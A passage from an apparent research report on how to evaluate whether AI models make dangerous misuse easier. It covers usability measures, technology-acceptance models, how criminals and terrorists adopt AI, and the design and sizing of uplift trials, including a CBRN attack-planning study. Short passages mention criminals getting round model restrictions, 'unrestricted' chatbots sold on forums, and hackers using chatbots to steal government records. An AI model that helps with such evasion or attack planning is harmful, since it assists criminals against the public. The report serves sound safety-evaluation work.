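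The other weakness of the comparison is that PGP worked whenever people used it correctly, so any novice who failed with it had used it wrongly. A novice can fail with a language model even after asking a good question, because the model may give a wrong answer.

### Watching people work

Usability researchers rely mainly on observed task trials, in which they watch people try to do something with a product. *Notes from Jakob Nielsen Online* reduces the method to three rules: get representative users, give them representative tasks, and keep quiet while they work. The third rule is easy to break, and the biologists in the Los Alamos pilot did so when they helped participants who were stuck.

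A task description can also give away too much. Whitten and Tygar wanted to know whether people would realise which security steps they needed, which they could not have learned by telling participants to carry out each step. They also needed participants to have a secret that seemed worth protecting. Similarly, if the instructions in a trial of dangerous skills list every step, the trial measures how well people follow instructions and misses the trouble that many novices have in working out what to ask.

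In a think-aloud study, participants work while saying what they are looking at, what they expect to happen and what confuses them. This can reveal why they fail. A computer log would show that someone had sent an unencrypted email, but not that they believed it was encrypted. However, talking can slow people down, and explaining a decision may lead them to catch a mistake they would otherwise have made, so it is better to measure completion rates and times in people who work silently, and to use a smaller think-aloud group to find out why people fail.

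Chat transcripts provide some of the same information without interrupting users, since they have to put their questions into words anyway. But transcripts don't show why a user ignored a good answer. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to write about their difficulties after each task, which helps, but people may forget failed attempts once they have found the answer.

A cheaper method, the cognitive walkthrough, needs no novices. Experts go through the software one step at a time, try to imagine what a beginner would understand, and look for likely mistakes. Whitten and Tygar used a walkthrough as well as their user test. They considered the walkthrough less objective than the user test but able to cover more possibilities.

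This makes walkthroughs attractive for tasks too dangerous to give to volunteers. But people who understand a subject are bad at imagining what it is like not to, which is also a flaw in OpenAI's test where pandemic experts wrote prompts as if they were novices. Researchers could check this by running a walkthrough and a trial on the same harmless task and counting how many of the novices' mistakes the experts had predicted.

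### Asking people how it felt

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire about how demanding a task was. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers can report the six ratings separately, average them, or give more weight to the kinds of demand that the person says mattered most. The questions are about the task and not the tool, so the results are most useful for comparing two groups that do the same task with different tools.

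The System Usability Scale asks about the tool. It has ten statements, and people rate their agreement with each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system is easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, for example that it is needlessly complex. The score is calculated like this:

1. For each odd item, subtract 1 from the answer.
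2. For each even item, subtract the answer from 5.
3. Add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5.

Each of the ten items contributes between 0 and 4 points, and the total is multiplied by 2.5 to give a score between 0 and 100. Someone who answers 4 to every odd item and 2 to every even item gets 3 points for each, and (10 × 3) × 2.5 = 75. Someone who carelessly answers 4 to everything gets 3 points for each odd item but only 1 for each even item, and (5 × 3 + 5 × 1) × 2.5 = 50. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements therefore prevents people who agree with everything from getting a high score.

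The scale measures the user's impression of a product, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that 75% of users succeeded or that the user finished three quarters of the task. The scale is quick and works for almost any product, so it could help evaluators compare a chat window with an app built on the same model. But a chatbot that gives clear, confident and wrong answers could still score well.

### When feelings and results disagree

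The two largest biology studies of novices both suggest that asking participants how they feel can't replace measuring whether they succeed. In Active Site's trial, participants filled in the NASA-TLX every day for each task they were working on. Average frustration was 5.1 in both groups in the first week, and by the eighth week it had fallen to 4.1 with AI and 4.5 without it. Average effort fell from 5.7 in both groups to 5.1 with AI and 5.4 without it. These differences are small compared with the spread of individual ratings, which were typically about two points from the average.

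The ratings fit the main result for the core sequence, which similar numbers of people in each group completed. They don't fit the results for cell culture, where people with AI succeeded sooner and with fewer attempts, possibly because everyone worked the same four-hour sessions. If AI makes one task easier, a participant can use the time saved to start the next one and feel just as busy. People who progressed further were also rating harder tasks, so the averages compare people at different stages. Giving the questionnaire at the same point in the same task would avoid this problem.

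In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised both accuracy and frustration. After statistical adjustment, the share of responses that expressed frustration was 38.6 percentage points higher with AI (interval 10 to 65 points). Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models took over tedious work but produced long answers that were hard to read.

This evidence is weaker than the size of the number suggests. Zhang and colleagues had a language model look for signs of frustration in participants' written comments instead of using the NASA-TLX, and only the participants with AI had been asked about frustrating moments. The unadjusted gap is also much smaller, with 31% of participants with AI and 22% of those without it expressing frustration at least once. For feeling overwhelmed, the adjusted estimate is 40 points higher with AI, but the unadjusted share is lower with AI (10% against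 21%). Zhang and colleagues warn against using the unadjusted shares to compare the groups, but such a large disagreement is still a reason for caution.

Participants with AI also tended to rate the tasks as less difficult. Someone can find a task easier but the tool more irritating, so a single question about "ease" may mix up the two. Evaluators who want to know how people felt should at least ask both groups the same questions, and ask about the task and the tool separately.

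### Determined users

Even a perfectly accurate measure of satisfaction would be a poor guide to what a determined person can do. ISO defines satisfaction relative to the user's needs and expectations. Someone who expects months of hard work may be satisfied with a clumsy tool that eventually gives the right answer, while a casual user may reject a better tool because it took ten minutes to install. Two models with the same satisfaction score could therefore differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

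Satisfaction matters more for people who aren't fully committed. Whitten and Tygar include it in their definition of usable security software, which requires that people are comfortable enough with the software to keep using it. An irritating tool may stop many casual users before they make a serious attempt, and the population argument depends partly on how many people make one. Whether a tool that seems easy attracts more users is a question for research on technology adoption.

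Measuring whether people give up is better than asking whether they are annoyed, but volunteers and attackers have different reasons to continue. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and 25 of the 153 still left early or missed too many sessions. People might have stopped on the first day if they were merely curious, or continued for much longer if they had a strong motive.

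The other four measures are more useful, although determination affects each of them differently. The completion rate depends on the time limit, though not on whether anyone enjoyed the work. Someone with a year could do better than a volunteer with eight weeks, so a rate from a short trial may be too low. Showing how the rate rises over time would better indicate what a patient person could achieve.

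Cost remains important even for highly motivated people, because someone who would tolerate any amount of frustration may still be unable to afford laboratory equipment or a thousand runs of an agent. Ease of first use matters little to someone prepared to practise for months. For that person, the useful measures of learnability are how much total practice people need to reach competence and whether they can do it without a teacher.

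Catching errors may be the hardest problem to solve by determination alone, because a user who doesn't know an answer is wrong has no reason to try harder. Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed the records of Active Site's cloning task and found that nearly half of the people with AI who failed had followed a plan that could not have worked. A more determined person might have checked more sources or made more attempts, but would still have needed some sign that the plan was bad.

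How much this matters depends on how quickly the task exposes a mistake. An attacker can run code and often see at once whether it works, even without understanding it. In a wet lab, the wrong piece of DNA may look just like the right one, and a novice can spend days on an experiment that was bound to fail.

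## Can technology acceptance research predict who will adopt a dangerous tool?

Technology acceptance research can suggest what makes people start using a tool, but it can't predict how many people will use one to cause severe harm. Its best-known models come from studies of ordinary software, often in offices where an employer introduces a new program and researchers ask the staff about it. The models are still useful because they separate ease of use from the other reasons for adopting a tool, some of which seem to matter more.

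### Usefulness and ease of use

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) proposed that two beliefs largely determine whether people use a computer system. Perceived usefulness is how strongly someone believes the system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how strongly they believe using it would take no effort. In the technology acceptance model, these beliefs shape people's intention to use the system, and the intention leads to use.

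Davis measured each belief with six statements, such as "Using the system would improve my job performance" for usefulness and "Learning to operate the system would be easy for me" for ease. People rate how likely or true each statement seems, so they can give a high score to a program that doesn't help them, as long as they think it does.

Davis tested the statements in two studies with 152 users and four programs, and calculated how strongly each belief correlated with use:

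| | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| Current use, as users reported it | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Future use, as users predicted it | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. Usefulness accounted for about 40% of the variation in current use (0.63² ≈ 0.40) and ease for about 20% (0.45² ≈ 0.20). In both studies, usefulness correlated significantly more strongly with use than ease did. People apparently put up with an awkward program if it does something they need, but have little reason to use an easy one that doesn't.

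If the same is true of dangerous tools, a model that gets results will attract more people than one that is merely pleasant to use. But the two beliefs are hard to separate. Davis's analysis suggested that ease may increase use mainly by making a system seem more useful. This is almost bound to happen with novices, because a tool they can't operate is useless to them. A simpler interface could therefore attract novices by leading them to expect better results, as well as by saving them effort.

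Ease also seems to matter most at the beginning. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) tested the model on 107 students who were new to a word processor. Ease had a small effect on the students' intentions to use the word processor, and this effect faded over the 14 weeks of the study. Usefulness still explained more than half of the variation in intentions at the end. This fits the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's cybersecurity trial, where AI helped novices most with the first questions.

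### Other people and outside support

By 2003 researchers had at least eight competing models of technology acceptance, with 32 factors between them. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, combined them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, or UTAUT, which has four main factors:

- Performance expectancy: whether people think the system will help them do their job better.
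- Effort expectancy: how easy they think the system is to use.
- Social influence: whether they think that people important to them want them to use it.
- Facilitating conditions: whether they think they have the resources, knowledge and support to use it.

The first three affect intention. Intention and facilitating conditions then affect actual use. The strength of these effects depends on the person's age, gender and experience with the system, and on whether they have a choice about using it.

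Venkatesh and colleagues followed 215 employees at four organisations that were introducing new software. The employees answered questionnaires after training, one month later and three months later, and the computers recorded how long they used the software. Among the 119 who could choose whether to use it, how easy they found the software predicted whether they intended to use it just after training, but not a month later. How useful they found it predicted their intention in all three questionnaires. Social influence predicted intention only where the employer had made the software compulsory.

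UTAUT explained 69% of the variation in intention, and 70% in a second test with 133 employees at two other organisations, but these figures overstate the model's strength. Without age, gender, experience and choice, the four factors explained only 27% and 30%. The high figures also combine three rounds of answers from the same people, and in any single round the full model explained between 45% and 48%. For actual use, the combined figures were 47% and 48%, so about half of the variation remained unexplained, even though the people in each organisation had received the same program and training.

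An older theory by the sociologist Everett Rogers concentrates on the innovation itself. Researchers have used it since the 1960s to study the spread of everything from farm tools to new ways of running organisations. Moore and Benbasat adapted its attributes for computer systems, and Venkatesh and colleagues list their version. An innovation should spread more easily if it:

- is better than what people used before
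- is easy to use
- fits their values, needs and experience
- produces results they can see and describe to others
- is visibly in use around them
- improves their standing with other people.

Rogers also included how easily people can try an innovation before committing to it. A curious person can test a free chatbot in a minute and lose nothing. Karahanna and colleagues, whom Venkatesh and colleagues cite, found that ease of use and the chance to try a system first helped to predict whether people adopted it. Among experienced users, only the system's advantage over the old one and its effect on their image predicted whether they kept using it. Venkatesh and colleagues found no effect of the chance to try a system first in their own data, so the evidence for that attribute is mixed.

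### Weaknesses of the models

Davis relied on users' own reports of how much they used a program. The correlation of 0.85 is especially doubtful because it compares people's beliefs about a program with their predictions of their own use. Anyone who felt optimistic while filling in the form would have given high answers to both. Later researchers, including Venkatesh and colleagues, dealt with this by measuring use directly. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* did the same for an email system.

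Intentions also don't always lead to action. In the word-processor study, the correlation between intention and use was 0.63 at the end of the 14 weeks, which leaves about 60% of the variation in use unexplained. The gap between intention and action could be much larger for a serious crime, which takes longer, costs more and gives people many chances to change their minds.

The samples also limit what this research can predict about attackers. Venkatesh and colleagues point out that three of the four earlier studies comparing these models used students, and that most tests questioned people well after they had accepted or rejected the technology. Their own study corrected both faults by following employees from the start. But an employee who receives training and technical support, and whose manager wants the project to succeed, is a poor proxy for someone planning an attack in secret.

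Ziyanak and Çelik (2024), in *Technology Acceptance Level of Dark Web Users*, surveyed people closer to the population of interest. The dark web is a part of the internet that people reach through software that hides their identity, and criminals use it heavily. Over eight months, the researchers took part in it under an assumed identity and gained the trust of some users. They then sent 200 survey invitations and received 174 complete responses. Their model added trust and perceived risk to Davis's two beliefs, and all the relationships they tested were statistically significant.

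The survey shows that researchers can reach people in hidden communities, but it doesn't show why people join them. Every respondent had used the dark web for at least two years, so the sample included nobody who had tried it and given up, or decided against it. All were men, and their use of the dark web doesn't mean they were criminals. They had also all agreed to answer a stranger's questions, which people with the most to hide were probably the least likely to do.

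### What attackers look for in a tool

Attackers have some concerns that ordinary users don't. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four factors that influence whether they adopt an AI tool:

- Cost: criminals who want money will adopt a tool that makes their existing work much cheaper.
- Scale: criminals and states will both want a tool that lets them attack many targets at once.
- Accessibility: opportunists with little experience will prefer tools that need little skill or money.
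- Evading defences: attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that is at least as good as their present methods at avoiding detection.

Accessibility is thus only one of four factors, and it matters mainly for attackers who, unlike a well-funded state, cannot hire people who know how to use a difficult tool.

The list is a reasonable guide to what evaluators should ask about, but it doesn't predict adoption by itself. Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied it to AI-written phishing messages, which seem to do well on all four factors, but found that few attackers had adopted them. One explanation, as with the phishing figures after ChatGPT's release, is that writing messages was not the main obstacle.

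Attackers may also ignore a powerful technique because a crude one works. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that make an AI system misread them. A 2013 paper on the subject has more than 18,000 citations, but they knew of no documented case of a malicious actor using the mathematical version to cause harm in a working system. People who wanted to fool a camera did simpler things, such as wearing a mask.

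Many would-be attackers belong to groups, and models of individual users leave out how groups make decisions. *Technology Acquisition by Terrorist Groups* (Jackson, 2001) uses research on how companies adopt technology to analyse terrorist groups. The factors it considers include the technology itself, the group's leadership, structure, money, people and surroundings, and its contacts with outsiders who could supply the technology. Two groups with access to the same chatbot could therefore differ in whether they adopt it. RAND (2007) reported that terrorist groups also pass deadly skills to each other, so a tool that only one group can operate may eventually help several.

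*Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2007) examined a random sample of terrorist incidents and found that groups differed significantly in the weapons and technology they chose. Predictions about a particular group would therefore be misleading if they were based on an average attacker.

According to the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, the technologies that violent groups and individuals outside governments find most useful are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and conceal, effective, suited to several purposes, mature, on sale commercially, and easy to customise. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, combine her list with an earlier one and sort the traits into three categories: capability (what the technology can do), availability (how easily a terrorist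 can use it) and effect (what it achieves). Four of Cronin's ten traits (accessible, cheap, simple and on sale) come under availability, which is close to what this report means by accessibility. Glazzard and colleagues warn that nobody has tested either list against evidence. A list drawn from weapons that spread may also miss cheap, simple weapons that never did.

They use these categories to judge affordances, meaning the things a tool lets a particular person do, whether or not its designers intended them. The Provisional IRA, for example, used a Swiss pocket timer for parking meters in its bombs. An affordance can also be false, meaning that the tool only seems to offer it. People decide whether to adopt a tool based on what they expect it to do, so a poor tool with a frightening reputation could attract many users without helping any of them.

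### Terrorists have been slow to adopt generative AI

Glazzard and colleagues rate generative AI highly for availability. It is free or cheap and easy to use, and it seems safe to many users. Exceptions include Chad, where only 13% of people used the internet in 2025. They think generative AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but they found little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities or makes their attacks much more effective.

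In *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, Wells (2025) also describes adoption as mostly experimental. Islamic State's Khorasan branch used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024, but this didn't become a regular method. AI-generated content appeared in only about 2% of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. Wells also discusses three violent incidents from 2025 whose perpetrators had used AI or said they had. AI didn't seem to provide anything in these incidents that would have been hard to get another way.

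Like Neves, Wells finds that criminals have adopted the same tools faster, especially for fraud, so difficulty of use is a poor explanation. Glazzard and colleagues suggest several others:

- Terrorists may have no operational problem that AI would solve.
- They may fear that investigators could read what they type.
- Supporters may see machine-made propaganda as inauthentic, particularly in movements that value religious authority.

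These reasons are plausible, but they come from experts' interpretation of public cases. Someone who used a chatbot for research and was never caught wouldn't appear in those cases.

Wells expects AI to turn up in more investigations simply because more people use it for everything. Terrorists were slow to adopt cryptocurrencies, partly because the public was too, but chatbots already have hundreds of millions of users. An investigator who finds a chatbot on a suspect's phone will need to know whether it made the suspect more capable or only replaced a search engine.

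### Cybercriminals and the appeal of older tools

The most detailed evidence on criminals comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They collected 97,895 forum threads on AI and related subjects, started between November 2022 and December 2025, from a large archive of cybercrime forums. They used software to sort the threads by topic and read about 3,200 of them closely. They found that AI had mainly benefited fraud, social media bots and other activities that criminals had already automated, and had not greatly reduced the skill newcomers needed.

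Beginner cybercriminals got little from AI coding tools because they already had something easier. Other cybercriminals sell or give away ready-made scripts, and some rent out services with customer support. Someone who can copy a working script has no reason to spend hours persuading a chatbot to write one that they can't debug. Skilled programmers benefited more because they could break a task into steps and recognise bad code. In Rogers's terms, AI was easy to try but offered beginners little advantage over what they already used.

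Perceived usefulness also differed from real usefulness. Sellers advertised "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly trained for crime and free of safety restrictions, and many forum users asked for free access. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these products helped beginners learn or build working tools. Self-described developers of one product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The market for such products, which Wells cites as a sign of how far criminals have adopted AI, does show demand, but the forum threads suggest that buyers often paid for capabilities the products only appeared to have.

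Social influence was stronger on the forums than among office workers who could choose whether to use a system. New members valued the contacts and the hacker identity, which a chatbot can't replace, as much as the knowledge. Experienced members mocked some attempts to write malicious software with AI, though they disagreed about whether using AI was lazy. UTAUT's questionnaire would probably miss much of this. Of its four statements about social influence, two concern whether important people think you should use a system and two concern support from management.

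Safeguards also seem to have discouraged use. By late 2024, forum users were complaining that ways around a model's restrictions were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some moved to models they could run themselves, which were slower and worse. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

These findings cover only the ordinary cybercrime underground, since Hughes and colleagues left out states and serious organised crime. People who use AI successfully may also keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that members would gain status and customers by demonstrating a method that worked, but this argument is weaker for thieves who work in private than for people who sell tools. The relatively unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal Mexican government records did much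 better than the beginners on the forums. The forum threads also predate Claude Mythos Preview, which found serious flaws for engineers without security training. Beginners would have a stronger reason to switch if a model could do the whole job without needing correction.

### What evaluators can measure before release

Evaluators can test a tool's features before its release, but they need other sources to learn about the people who might misuse it.

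| Influence on adoption | Before release | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ease and learning time | Trials with novices | Skills of real attackers |
| Cost | Price, equipment and hours of work | What attackers pay now |
| Usefulness | Uplift on a safe task | Tools and services attackers already have |
| Evading defences | Tests against known defences | How attackers and defenders adapt |
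| Trust in the tool | Little | Forum posts, interviews and seized messages |
| Group norms | Almost nothing | Intelligence and research on particular groups |
| Motive | Almost nothing | Police and intelligence data |

A tool's usefulness is hard to measure because attackers compare it with what they already have. A trial might find that novices with a model do much better than novices with a search engine. But if real beginners can buy a ready-made service, the model may have little advantage over that service, and few of them will switch. The trial's result, though correct, would then be a poor guide to adoption.

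The information in the right-hand column is hard to get. Büscher and Kusche (2025), in *Monitoring new and emerging technologies in order to prevent extremism*, describe a German project that tries to identify technologies extremists might misuse. They conclude that because researchers lack access to extremist and terrorist sources, they have to rely mainly on experts. Expert judgment is better than nothing, but in the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, the experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers. Police records are more direct but usually arrive long after a model's release.

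### Why a survey of volunteers can't estimate attempts

Researchers can't solve this problem by showing volunteers a tool and asking whether they would use it to cause harm, because the people of interest are far too rare. Suppose that one person in a million makes an attempt each year, as in the earlier worked example. A survey of 10,000 people would include, on average, 0.01 of them. If nobody said yes, the researchers could rule out only rates above about 300 per million (3 ÷ 10,000, at 95% confidence), which is 300 times the assumed rate. They would need about three million volunteers to rule out rates above one in a million.

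Even that calculation assumes that everyone answers accurately. A real attacker would have good reason to tick no. If one volunteer in 1,000 ticked yes by mistake or as a joke, the survey of 10,000 would count ten would-be attackers, a thousand times the expected number.

A better acceptance model wouldn't solve the problem, because correlations show which people use a tool more than others, not how many people use it. If everyone in Davis's studies had used the programs twice as much, the correlations would have been the same. UTAUT could explain most of the variation in intention among office workers and still be no help in estimating how many people in a country would try to build a weapon.

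The questions also make little sense to people without a harmful goal. Davis's statements are about whether a system would help someone do their job. Ordinary volunteers have no job to do with a dangerous tool, so they would have to imagine being an attacker, and their answers would depend on what they imagined.

A trial with volunteers can show how people behave once they have been given a harmless goal. If 40% start a difficult task with a simple app and only 20% start it with a program they must install, the app clearly removes an obstacle. This doesn't mean the app would double the number of attacks, because it would make a difference only to people who have some motive but give up easily, and the trial can't show how many of them there are.

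## How should an accessibility evaluation be designed?

An accessibility evaluation should randomly assign people with a stated level of skill to attempt a safe task with or without the model, then compare their results with the model's own results on that task. This kind of trial takes too long to repeat for every release, so developers also need faster measures, but these are of little use until someone has checked them against results from real people.

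### Name the harm and the user

The organisers should start by choosing one harm and one stage on the way to it. "Biological risk" is too broad to test, because planning, buying materials and laboratory work need different skills, and a model may help with only one of them. A trial could instead measure how much a model, used through its ordinary chat window, helps people with one college biology course to write a workable plan in two days.

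An accessibility evaluation should describe the user's knowledge of the field, experience with AI, time and money. Experience with AI is easy to overlook, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends asking participants about it before the trial and planning separate analyses for those with more and less experience.

Amazon set explicit limits of this kind in one of the largest studies so far, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The study tested an unreleased model with 527 participants, who planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. For the first three fields, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. For the nuclear field, they could have taken no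 more than two relevant courses and didn't need any. The scenarios also fixed the attacker's resources at $75,000 for the nuclear scenario and $7,500 for the others.

Gupta and colleagues excluded complete beginners because they thought beginners couldn't act on a model's instructions. The trial could have tested this assumption, which becomes less safe as agents take over more of the work. The trial also excluded people with more training because they could already plan an attack without AI. But trained people can still fail, and in the population argument a model that raises their chances of success may matter as much as one that helps novices. Amazon's limits suit a threshold about undergraduates, but the results don't carry over to people with less or more training.

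### Choose safe stand-in tasks

Volunteers can't carry out the real harm, so they need a substitute task. One option is a harmless version of the physical work. Active Site, for example, chose a virus that volunteers could work with safely because it can't replicate by itself. Another option is to plan the real attack without carrying it out, as Amazon's participants did. Planning keeps the dangerous subject matter, but experts have to guess whether the plan would work, and volunteers may learn things the organisers don't want them to know.

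Vaccaro and colleagues propose a systematic way to choose stand-ins. They describe each task with 18 numbers for features such as its complexity, the knowledge and tools it needs, and how easily others could detect it. Comparing the numbers for two tasks gives a similarity score. Researchers would then run trials on many pairs of tasks to find out how similar two tasks must be before uplift on one predicts uplift on the other.

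In the worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives an 88% chance that the stand-in is good enough. The parameters are invented for illustration and not very plausible, because a stand-in with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of being good enough. The standard for "good enough" is also low. It requires a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, so the stand-in could account for as little as 6% of the variation in uplift on the real one (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

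Properly checking a safe stand-in for a dangerous task would require a trial of the dangerous task too, so researchers can only compare safe tasks with each other and assume that the same relationship holds for dangerous ones. Even closely related safe tasks can give different results. In Active Site's trial, people with AI were ahead of those without it in cell culture but slightly behind in cloning, so either task would have been a poor stand-in for the other. Using several stand-ins is therefore safer than relying on one.

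### Fix the comparison tools

The three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend as a minimum are:

- Human alone: people do the task with search engines, documentation and other ordinary tools.
- AI alone: the model does the same task without a user.
- Human with AI: people do the task with the model, through the interface that real users would have.

Suppose people alone score 10%, the model alone scores 40% and people with the model score 30%. The uplift is 20 points and the accessibility gap is 10 points. If people with the model had scored 50%, they would have beaten both the model alone and people alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. Without the model-alone condition, the organisers couldn't tell whether people had added anything to the model's answers or just passed them on. Amazon's study had no such condition, so we can't calculate an accessibility gap from its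 results.

The uplift ratio (U) that Vaccaro and colleagues use is the score with the model divided by the score without it, so scores of 30% and 10% give a ratio of 3. An infinite ratio is a useful warning if the task is impossible without the model, but a small trial can't establish this. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed with ordinary tools. In a control group of 76, there is a 22% chance that nobody succeeds (0.98⁷⁶ ≈ 0.22), and a single success in the group with the model would then make the ratio infinite. If nobody succeeds in either group, as happened on one of the coding tasks Zhang and colleagues used, the ratio is undefined.

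It is better to report both success rates and an interval for the difference than a ratio, which is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model. Zero successes among 76 people is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4% (3 ÷ 76). If 12% succeeded with the model, that would suggest roughly a threefold rise or more, which is still alarming.

The organisers also have to keep the experimental conditions separate. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people in the control group can use a chatbot at home after a session, and that participants who know each other may share what they have learned. The developer may also update the model during the trial, so the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest using a fixed version.

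### Vary skill and interface

A trial with one kind of user and one interface can't show which of them limits the result. The simplest solution is a two-by-two design, in which novices and trained people each use either a plain chat window or an agent. These scores are invented:

| | Plain chat | Agent | Gain from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Trained users | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
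| Gain from training | 40 points | 20 points | |

The average effect of the interface is 20 points, midway between 30 and 10, and the average effect of skill is 30 points, midway between 40 and 20. The interaction is how much the effect of one depends on the other. The agent helps novices 20 points more than it helps trained users (30 − 10), which halves the advantage of training.

To measure uplift as well, evaluators need a control group at each skill level that works with other tools instead of the model. Suppose novices score 5% with other tools, 10% with a chat window and 40% with an agent, while trained users score 45%, 50% and 60%. The chat window then adds 5 points for both groups, and the agent adds 35 points for novices and 15 for trained users.

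The organisers can assign the interface at random within each skill group, but they can't randomly assign years of training. Trained participants may also be older or more interested in the task, so part of the 30-point effect of skill might have another cause. The organisers can randomise experience with AI, though, by first giving a random half of the novices a course in using the model.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials to vary how much computing the model uses for each answer, whether it has had specialised training, and whether people can practise over repeated sessions. Each factor with two settings doubles the number of groups, so five factors would need 32. It makes more sense to vary the one or two factors most likely to change after release, for example by adding an agent that the developer plans to offer to everyone.

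### Set the decision rule in advance

Before the trial, the organisers should write down which result would lead to stronger safeguards. Otherwise they can pick a favourable measure afterwards.

In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues divided the participants in each field into three groups. One group planned an attack without the model for six hours, then spent four hours on a second day improving the plan with the model. Another only planned without the model, and the third only planned with it. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan ("generative uplift") from its help in improving an existing one ("revisionist uplift").

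A pool of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in areas such as terrorism or policing scored each plan, and another expert joined if the graders disagreed strongly. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, was at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in improved plans.

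| Field | Plans with expert-level instruction from the model | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only in the radiological field, although all four fields exceeded their 10% threshold for expert-level instruction. A test of the instructions alone would therefore have flagged all four. The chemical and radiological fields had almost the same share of expert-level instruction but different uplift results, which is good evidence that the quality of a model's answers doesn't determine how much they help. Amazon then added training data and filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

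The comparison for improved plans is seriously flawed because nobody spent the second day revising a plan without the model. Some of the improvement may have come from four more hours of work. Amazon could have fixed this by inviting the control group back for a second day with only the internet.

Requiring both kinds of uplift to fail a model is also risky, because a model that greatly helped people start from nothing would pass if it didn't help them revise. The two kinds moved in opposite directions in at least one field. A rule meant to protect the public should probably fail a model that provides either kind.

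A study that finds "no material uplift" may still have missed a real effect. In the biological field, 49 people planned from scratch with the model and 90 without it. Comparing groups of that size can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more, and correcting for multiple tests makes smaller effects even harder to find. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues object to strict corrections in safety studies and would report corrected and uncorrected results side by side. They also want organisers to prove safety instead of assuming it from a non-significant result. If a ten-point rise would be worrying, the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie below ten points.

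### Work out how many people the trial needs

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from testing at the two-sided 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power).

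In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. To detect a doubling to 13.2%, a new trial would need about 320 people per group (7.84 × 0.176 ÷ 0.00436), or 640 in all. The table gives rounded figures for other effects.

| Success rate with AI | Per group, 80% power | Per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% (1.5 times) | 1,090 | 1,800 |
| 13.2% (double) | 320 | 530 |
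| 19.8% (triple) | 100 | 160 |
| 33% (five times) | 30 | 50 |

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They give a fivefold rise as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, and Active Site's groups of 76 and 77 were big enough to detect a rise of that size. But a doubling could matter a great deal if many people might try, and detecting it with 95% power takes 530 people per group.

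*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter standard, accepting a new causal claim only at p < 0.005, one tenth of the usual limit, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. Detecting a doubling with 80% power then takes about 540 people per group. The two recommendations require similar resources, and the choice between them should depend on how the result will be used. If the result only triggers safeguards that the company can later relax, the company can tolerate a few false alarms. A scientific claim that others will build on needs the stricter standard.

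Real trials need even more people. If one in five people in the control group secretly used the model and doubled their chances of success, the control group's success rate would rise from 6.6% to 7.9%, and the trial would need about 530 people per group instead of 320. In the two-by-two example, 40 people in each of the four groups would be enough to detect the average effect of the interface, but detecting the interaction would take 160 in each.

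An evaluation can use fewer participants if it scores progress instead of only success or failure. Suppose a task has 22 steps, and people complete 9.5 on average without the model and 11 with it, with a standard deviation of 5. About 175 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. However, people who complete more steps may still fail the task.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects this approach. After a pilot with ten people, it concludes that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and that statistical power is the wrong goal. It argues that regulators don't currently need one unambiguous answer. Detailed description is the best use of a pilot, since it can reveal a confusing task or interface before hundreds of people encounter it. But developers have thresholds, and to decide whether a model has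 crossed one, they need an estimate of how often people succeed.

### Grade how actionable the answers are

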